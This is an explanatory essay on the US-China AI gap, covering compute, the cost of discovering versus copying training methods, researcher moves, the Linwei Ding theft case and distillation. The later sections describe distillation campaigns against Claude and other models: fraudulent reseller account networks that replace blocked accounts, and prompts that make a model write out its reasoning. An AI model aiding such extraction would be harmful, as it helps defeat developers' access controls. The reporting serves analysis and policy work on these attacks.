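Many Chinese developers now have far less compute than their American competitors. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), Ho concludes that better efficiency probably can't make up for a difference of that size.

He argues that a better method narrows the gap between developers only if it helps the one with less compute more than it helps the leader. If a method makes everyone three times as efficient, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

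Ho thinks richer developers will probably innovate faster than poorer ones. They can test more ideas and pay more for researchers. He puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some methods also save more in large runs, which favours developers that can afford such runs. A poorer developer could still try to innovate faster, and it has more reason to take risks on ideas that save compute, because a failed run costs it less than a failed frontier run costs the leader.

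The poorer developer could instead copy methods, but the leader can copy too, especially from developers that publish. Copying also takes at least one new training run, during which the leader keeps improving. Ho thinks distillation helps followers more than leaders, and guesses that it could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. He admits that his evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning models could change the result.

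Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, takes a stronger position. It describes better algorithms as a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it, and adds that developers need compute to find them. Anthropic expects that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act against chip smuggling and distillation.

Chips alone probably wouldn't produce a lead that long. The paper cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. With G at 15, that advantage amounts to a lead of just under 11 months. A lead of 12 to 24 months would require 15 to 225 times as much effective compute, so better methods that China did not obtain would have to supply the remaining factor of 1.4 to 20. If methods improve faster than 3× a year, that factor has to be larger.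 Anthropic's forecast therefore depends heavily on keeping methods and model outputs, as well as chips, from Chinese developers.

### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence against Ho's conclusion is that the followers have stayed close to the leaders. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of benchmark performance. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

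The gap may be wider in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short tasks it performed about as well as an American model from February 2026, and on longer ones about as well as one from November 2025, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model in this area when it came out. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different set of security tests.

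Direct comparisons between countries give similar figures. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates six to seven months. The gap may be growing. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a possible lag of up to nine months as chip controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation.

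| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours, late 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6.5 months |
| ChinaTalk, late 2026 | Chinese and American models | 6 to 7 months |
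| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors, possible future lag | Up to 9 months |

A small percentage gap in performance can represent months of work. The state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) seems to contradict these estimates, since it reported in October that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind, the smallest gap on record. But on Epoch AI's index, where the top model scores 166 and the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a 3% gap would be 5 points, or about four months.

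None of these comparisons covers every model. Those based on public releases miss models that companies keep to themselves, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected partners in April 2026. This makes the American lead look smaller than it is. But some Chinese developers have stopped publishing the weights of their best models, so comparisons that use open-weight models may overstate how far behind China is.

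80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. When effective compute grows 15× to 50× a year, that advantage amounts to a lead of 8 to 12 months. Chinese developers' observed lag is six and a half months, which corresponds to a four- to eightfold gap in effective compute. They therefore seem to make up a factor of between two and four through copying, distillation, or better use of their chips. That agrees with Ho's guess that followers can narrow the gap severalfold but not close it. The comparison is rough, because the sixteenfold figure covers all of each country's AI computing power, not just the chips its best developers train on.

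ChinaTalk estimated that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow America closely. That is slightly more than the 12 months the formula gives for a sixteenfold gap when methods improve 3× a year.

With leads this short, individual secrets matter. A rival that obtained one method with a 2× gain would cut a lag of six and a half months by two to three months. A difference in chip supply can lengthen the lag by a similar amount. The lag would grow to nine months if the gap in effective compute roughly doubled. That would take about a year if both countries' methods improved equally fast while American training compute grew 5× and Chinese training compute only 2.5×.

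## Why finding a method costs more than copying it

Chinese developers seem to make up for part of their shortage of chips by using methods that other companies paid to find. Finding a method is expensive mainly because most ideas fail, and a developer may not learn that an idea fails until it has used a lot of compute to test it. A developer that copies a method can skip many of these failures, but it still needs skilled engineers, its own training run and several months.

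### Paying for ideas that fail

Developers usually try an idea on a small model first, because small tests use little compute. If the idea helps, they repeat the test on larger models, because its benefit can change with scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas with 10²⁰ FLOP each, the best 10 with 10²² FLOP each, and the best 3 with 10²³ FLOP each, and only one still helps in the largest tests. The whole search takes about 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A rival that knew which idea worked could repeat all three of its tests with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Knowing only which two ideas failed in the largest tests would save a rival nearly half the compute used in the search.

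Published accounts of such searches are rare. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its methods, released one for Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) counted 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82.2% of which went to experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. At $2 an hour, that development work cost about $13.7 million and the final runs about $3 million. These figures exclude another 4.9 million GPU-hours, on slower chips, that the institute used to generate training data.

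Experiments took 68.5% of the compute for pre-training, but more than 91% at every stage of post-training. In an earlier study of models that the institute had mainly pre-trained, experiments took only about half of the total compute. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, each with its own data and settings to try out. If they are right, experiments will take a larger share of the compute as training gets more complicated.

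### How companies divide their compute

Commercial developers show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on computing for research and development (R&D) with the estimated cost of the final training runs of their released models. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

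| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax and Zhipu disclosed their R&D spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The OpenAI total is less certain because Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and charged another $1 billion to 2024 as one year's share of research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two, so it counted $2 billion for research compute.

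The costs of the final runs are estimates for all three companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Measuring in dollars also overstates how many operations go into experiments, because chips sit idle more often between short tests than during one long run.

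The OpenAI figures are also old, and the split between experiments and final runs may have changed as the company has grown. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and the company has since committed to spending around $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026.

The remaining 77–90% pays for finding methods, but also for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never release, and a copier may need to do some of that too. OpenAI's figures therefore suggest that a copier could save at most about nine-tenths of the compute bill, and probably much less.

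### How much compute published methods took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses published papers to estimate how much compute it takes to develop new training methods. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, including those the two models inherited from their predecessors. For each method, he added up the compute used for every experiment in the original paper and recorded how powerful the hardware was.

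The experiments for the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs. Nine of the 36 methods took almost no operations, typically because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware, such as one way of splitting a model across chips that required a cluster about as powerful as 480 H100s.

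Among the methods that did require training, the compute for experiments grew 2.5× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9× to 3.4×), and the power of the hardware grew 2.1× a year. Computing got cheaper by only 1.3× a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

Barnett then asked whether researchers could still have developed these methods under a limit on compute. Limiting them to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight H100s, would have ruled out only about half of the methods. He concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival states, which already have far more hardware than that. If the trends continue, the median method in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s or, if it requires training, 10²⁴ FLOP. Limits at those levels might slow research, though they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what frontier runs used in 2025.

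The conclusion is sound for published experiments, but these are probably a small part of the search for new methods. Barnett's figures for all 36 methods add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of the roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ in V3's main training pass. At OpenAI, experiments and other development work cost nine times as much as the final runs. The papers leave out failed ideas and much of the later testing at scale, and Barnett's list includes no post-training methods or methods that companies kept secret. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips could have run smaller tests and abandoned bad ideas sooner. His figures therefore don't establish the minimum compute a country needs to do this research, and chip limits could slow the search more than the published experiments suggest.

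### What a copier still has to pay for

If copying a method let a developer skip most experiments, followers should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu tested this by comparing OpenAI with two followers, MiniMax and Zhipu. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI. Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, but both followers spent far more on other development work than on final runs.

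Instructions rarely contain everything an engineer needs to copy a training method. They leave out tacit skill, which people acquire by practice and find hard to write down, such as a sense of which warning signs in a training run matter. Settings also don't transfer perfectly from one model to another. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's developers ran each stage of post-training several times to find the best settings for their base model, because theory gave them little guidance. A copier with a different base model would have to repeat some of that work. Even after their search, the developers lost at least a day of a five-day reinforcement-learning run to instability.

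The copier must also wait for its own training run. The largest Olmo 3 model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on 1,024 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 probably trained for 90 to 165 days. If a new run takes three months and effective compute grows 15× a year, the leader's effective compute roughly doubles before the copier's run finishes.

### How quickly others rebuilt AlphaFold 2 and o1

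In late 2020, DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a fairly close imitation called RoseTTAFold. According to Epoch AI, the team knew some broad features of AlphaFold 2's design, including its use of attention, but not the detailed design or how DeepMind had trained it. DeepMind published those details on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out, too late to help the team.

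The academics' copy, RoseTTAFold, was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, with an average accuracy score of 80.3% against 90.2% on proteins from the 2020 protein-prediction competition. It took an estimated 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. The academics had recovered much of the capability from an outline, but lacking DeepMind's unpublished details probably explains part of the remaining gap.

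Other developers imitated OpenAI's o1 even sooner. Several released reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, though nobody has publicly confirmed it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make its head start longer than the gap between release dates.

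An announcement alone helps competitors, because once they know something is possible, they can justify putting many more people and chips on it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved after one had shown it could be done. However, some of o1's imitators may already have been working on reasoning or may have trained on o1's answers, so the announcement may not fully explain their speed.

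A secret can therefore stop giving its owner a lead even if nobody steals it. A method with a 10× gain gives a lead of about 10 months if rivals never learn it and have to catch up by other means. Reasoning training gave a gain of roughly that size on some benchmarks, yet DeepSeek's R1 ended OpenAI's public lead after about four months. Security could have prevented rivals from stealing the code, but customers could still see what o1 did. To keep the idea to itself for longer, OpenAI would have had to delay a product it wanted to sell.

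### Do fewer chips make researchers more inventive?

Villasenor and other critics of chip controls expect a chip shortage to push followers to invent more efficient methods. But Epoch AI observes that the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

Of the 36 methods on Barnett's broader list, companies developed 29 and universities developed 7. American institutions contributed to 24, and Chinese ones developed 6. The Chinese number is probably too high, because developers tend to cite their own work and five of the six are DeepSeek methods used in DeepSeek's own model. The American number may be inflated in the same way, since the other model is Meta's.

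DeepSeek's methods are also poor examples of invention with few chips. Three of them, including the compressed memory and mixture-of-experts design used in V3, are among the five methods on Barnett's list whose experiments used the most compute. DeepSeek may have had less compute than its American competitors, but it had enough to test ideas at large scale.

The record doesn't show that abundant compute made the leaders inventive. Many universities could have run the published experiments for the Transformer, so Google's advantage may have been its researchers. University researchers also produced some of the most useful methods on the list, including FlashAttention and AdamW, a rule for adjusting weights that both Llama 3 and V3 use. A fair test would compare how many methods laboratories find per researcher, but the list doesn't contain that information. A shortage of compute may well change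 what researchers look for. Barnett expects those under tight limits to favour methods that are cheap to develop and useful for small models. But the record gives little reason to expect them to find more methods overall.

### When AI systems do the research

All these costs could change if AI systems take over the search. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning that better AI speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating without any more people or chips. Their condition is

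r × s × k > 1

Here r is how strongly research effort improves methods, s is how much one point of AI capability adds to research effort, and k is how much better methods add to capability. They set r at 1 because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both grown about 3× a year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and put k at about 6.5, so a tenfold improvement in methods adds about 15 points. The condition is then met if s exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

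Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure is at most 9% per index point. In a survey, engineers at Anthropic said Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit, but also that it is growing.

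The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on r. If methods improve 10× a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort grows 3×, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may have grown faster recently, which would lower r. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that methods might improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. With r at 0.5, the threshold would be 31%. Progress was probably not self-sustaining in September 2026, but this depends on how fast methods improve, which is disputed.

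Researchers also disagree about whether a shortage of compute for experiments would limit AI researchers. If every new idea needs a large test, a thousand extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips. The companies' large spending on experiments and Paino's remark support this view. But about half the methods on Barnett's list would have been possible with eight H100s, and better researchers might learn more from each small test. An earlier study by Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily developers can substitute researchers for experiment compute, but its results were inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who add that nobody knows whether experiment compute has to grow along with training compute. If it does, adding AI researchers will help much less.

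Epoch AI's Ho expects compute limits to be strong, but not strong enough to rule out a rapid acceleration. Forethought argues that a lack of data would slow such an acceleration but not stop it, though it accepts that a lack of training compute could plausibly prevent one.

Faster research would make each secret lose value sooner. If methods improved 30× a year, the 10-month lead from a 10× method would shrink to about five and a half months.

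The same threshold determines whether an early lead grows or shrinks. Suppose two developers have equal staff and chips, but one has better methods and therefore AI that is better at research. Below the threshold, the next improvements get harder to find faster than the leader's AI gets better at finding them, so the leader improves more slowly than the follower and the gap closes. Above it, the leader improves faster and the gap widens, so even a small advantage in methods could become a large one.

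A thief could then gain more from stealing a model that can do AI research than from stealing any one method, if it had enough chips to run many copies. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The stolen model might also supply some of the tacit skill that a copier normally lacks. Forethought expects AI systems to work poorly with newly invented methods at first, because people have written so little about them, and expects developers to respond by generating many training examples. A model trained on those examples would already be able to use its developer's secret methods, and anyone who stole its weights would get that ability too.

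## How methods and capabilities reach rivals

Training methods usually spread because developers publish them and researchers take what they know to new jobs. Hackers and employees have also stolen confidential files from AI companies, though no public case shows a government stealing a training method from an AI developer. Anyone who can send questions to a model can also train another model on its answers, which passes on some of its abilities but not the method behind them.

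### What developers still publish

A published method reaches every competitor on the same day, usually with evidence that it works. Competitors still have to write the code and pay for a training run, but they can start at once.

The leading American companies stopped publishing most of their methods after 2022. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave test results but left out the model's size, design, training data, training compute and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

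Chinese developers have continued to disclose much more. DeepSeek's report on V3 explains how the company balanced the load between experts and trained with 8-bit numbers, and it lists the GPU-hours each stage took. MiniMax published a change in numerical precision that let reinforcement learning improve its model further. Readers can't repeat DeepSeek's whole run, because the company didn't release its training data, but these reports describe individual methods well enough for others to try them.

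American developers can read these reports too. Epoch AI points out that large labs still follow the academic literature, and that copying is easiest when a competitor's models are open. DeepSeek publishes far more about its training than OpenAI or Anthropic does, so publication may now help the American leaders more than it helps DeepSeek. The American companies also have more chips with which to apply the methods.

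Releasing a model's weights gives rivals its capabilities immediately, but not the methods used to train it. Whether a company releases weights depends on its strategy at the time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in July 2024 arguing for open models. By April 2026, according to Epoch AI, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and offer open versions "eventually". Baidu cited DeepSeek's example when it gave up its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba has released the weights of most of its models since mid-2024 but kept its best ones closed. A rival that relies on other companies' open weights could therefore lose access to new models at short notice.

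### What researchers take to their next job

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) said that algorithmic secrets are often a few sentences long, and that researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one employer or country to another. Toner runs the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

Someone hired from a competitor can be more useful than a stolen document, because they bring tacit skill and know which alternatives failed. Their new employer can use this knowledge as soon as they start work.

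The compute saved by such moves is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from companies with a lot of compute to companies with less, such as from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral AI, but that many also move in the opposite direction. As a rough guide to the size of such effects, it cites an economic study in which a company's market value rose by 2–3% when other companies working on similar technology increased their research spending by 10%. That figure covers every way knowledge passes between companies, and it measures market value rather than compute. Still, the result suggests that a company normally gets only part of the benefit of its competitors' research.

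Employers can sue when they think a departing employee has taken secrets. xAI has brought trade-secret suits against a former engineer and against OpenAI, though courts may reject the allegations in such suits. Suing works better for protecting files than for protecting what employees remember, because a judge can order someone to return a document, but it is hard to prove that an engineer chose a setting because of something learned in a previous job.

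Much of the worry about staff moves concerns China. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States were from China and 37% were American, compared with 27% and 31% three years earlier. MacroPolo counted specialists across the country, so the figures do not show the makeup of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, although the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which repeats them from the South China Morning Post, also describes the 38% as a share of laboratory employees.

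According to Epoch AI, the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Chinese researchers have tended to see the United States as the most desirable place to work. While that lasts, the movement of researchers mostly benefits American developers. Estimating how many people take methods to China would require knowing how many researchers leave American laboratories for Chinese ones each year and what they worked on before they left.

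### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by an employee, Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account. Meanwhile, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, discussed making him its chief technology officer, and he began setting up his own company, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

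Google did not know about either connection. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identification card to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the documents to his own computer.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, and a network card for moving data quickly between machines. They also described the software that lets chips communicate and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer.

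The list includes no training algorithms. Like DeepSeek's DualPipe, the cluster software could shorten a training run but not reduce the number of operations it requires. The chip designs would have been harder to use. Toner explains that a thief also needs a factory that can make advanced chips, and nearly all of these belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC.

A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage charges, which require proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's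 colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023, after he had copied the documents, Ding hoped to make money from the Chinese government.

The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal.

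Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, shared or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. But when the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies in October, it said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

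The case shows that one employee could copy confidential files for about a year and keep his job for months afterwards. It is much weaker evidence that theft speeds up a rival, since none of these accounts describes a computer or model built from the documents.

### Break-ins and suspected spies

A 2023 break-in at OpenAI comes closer to the theft of a training method. An attacker got into the company's internal communication channels and took information about how it develops its technology. Toner counts this as a theft of algorithmic secrets, but she doesn't say which methods the attacker learned about or attribute the break-in to any government. The headline of the New York Times article she cites presents Chinese theft as a future possibility, referring to fears that China "could, too".

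The public learned of the break-in only the following year, when that article appeared in July 2024. Other thefts may still be secret, especially if the victims never noticed them or didn't want to alarm investors. Successful spies also have good reason to stay hidden. The lack of a public case involving a state is therefore only weak evidence that states have not stolen methods.

Developers also depend on the security of their suppliers. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that provides training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. A thief who breaks into such a supplier may get material made for several developers without breaching any of them. But Toner does not link the hackers to a rival developer, and they took data rather than training methods.

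Jacob Coxon has made a much stronger claim. He spent three years on pre-training research at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a podcast interview reported in October, he said he was 90% confident that China already had spies at both companies. He argued that a bigger American lead would help little because China could steal the latest advances whenever it wanted and catch up.

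Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible. Antena 3's account includes no evidence from either man. Coxon would have learned from his former work how easily an employee could take a training method, but not necessarily whether anyone was doing so for China, which security staff and intelligence agencies usually investigate.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting companies' AI models and source code. CNN says these hackers have a range of motives, including extortion, so the report does not confirm Coxon's claim either.

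### How distillation works

A follower can distill a stronger model without espionage. It writes a large number of questions, sends them to the model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It discards bad answers, such as computer programs that fail their tests, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest token by token.

Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student model learned to match the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible answer. These probabilities carry more information than the answer alone because they also show which wrong answers had relatively high probabilities. A company that distils a competitor's model usually has only the text of its answers. Distilling a company's own models is legal and common. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini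 models into the cheaper Flash versions.

The student learns to behave like the teacher on questions similar to those in the training set. If the answers include a reasoning trace (the teacher's step-by-step working), the student can learn to work through problems in the same way. But the answers don't reveal the teacher's training recipe, so the follower's next pre-training run will be no more efficient than the last.

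Reasoning traces are valuable enough that some followers devise prompts to extract them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which DeepSeek asked Anthropic's Claude model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. The result is a plausible reconstruction, which may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used. It can still be good training material if the steps lead correctly from the question to the answer.

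A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so the grades could serve as rewards in training. Other followers can have a teacher write tens of thousands of new tasks for their own models to practise on. Followers can therefore get some of the tasks and grading from a competitor. Lambert and Millidge both think followers have to do reinforcement learning mostly for themselves, and they are probably right about the learning itself.

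### How much compute distillation saves

The clearest public example comes from DeepSeek, which used its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher when it fine-tuned several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. The fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI estimates came to around 4 billion tokens.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
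|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Training the largest of these Qwen models on one pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 1/5,000 of the compute that went into R1. A follower saves far less than 5,000×, however, because this figure leaves out the compute Alibaba had already used to pre-train the Qwen models.

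Epoch AI found that the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute than models normally need to reach the same scores on GPQA Diamond, and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH.

The difference between the two tests is a reason not to read too much into either figure. A 7-billion-parameter student came within five points of R1 on MATH but fell 22 points short in science. The smallest student scored 33.8% in science, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A few billion tokens seem to be enough to teach a small model to set out a mathematical solution, but a small model can't store all the facts that a large one can. Epoch AI's Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

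The Olmo 3 models offer a second estimate of the gain from distillation, based on a wider range of tests. They did better than the best open models of their size while training on about a sixth as many tokens, which at equal model size means about a sixth of the training compute. Better data and other methods also contributed, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on that gain. The token count leaves out the 4.9 million GPU-hours that Olmo's developers used to generate training data. A follower that sends its questions to a competitor's model avoids most of that work.

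OpenAI's small models also suggest that distillation can preserve much of a larger model's capability. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that depend on remembering facts, and users who compare two short answers may not notice this.

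These three cases measure different things (pre-training compute, tokens and parameters), so they can't be properly averaged. Ho concludes only that they weakly suggest a severalfold saving across a broad range of abilities. With effective compute growing 15× a year, a threefold saving equals about five months of growth and a fivefold saving about seven.

A follower can get these savings only from a model it can query. If the leader keeps its best model for internal use or selected partners, the follower has to learn from an older one.

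### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo that accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of taking American capabilities through distillation. Yusuf Mahmood, in written testimony to the same committee, quotes the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic blocked. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

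The table gives Anthropic's counts. The estimates of tokens use Lambert's suggestion, which Epoch AI repeats, of about 10,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, images |
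| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published the records. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. But its claims are specific enough that the companies could have answered them in detail.

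Outsiders have tried to detect distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. One reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic might have trained its models on data from DeepSeek's. A model could also pick up such phrases from web pages that people wrote with another model's help.

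The American government made the same accusation on 23 April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. He wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International. He also wrote that they let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The word "appear" leaves open the possibility that distilled models do better on tests than in ordinary use.

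On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February post. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign against Claude. The agencies said that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies cautiously described the Chinese state as "likely" aware of the campaigns. They did not claim that the government had ordered them.

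China rejected the accusations each time. Its embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*) and described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said this progress reflected the country's own strength in science and technology. China has also said, correctly, that distillation is common in the industry, but that doesn't answer the claim that these companies used fraudulent accounts.

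### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

In the advisory, the agencies say that the six companies' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", as quoted by CyberScoop. The agencies' main reason for this assessment, quoted by CNN, is the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

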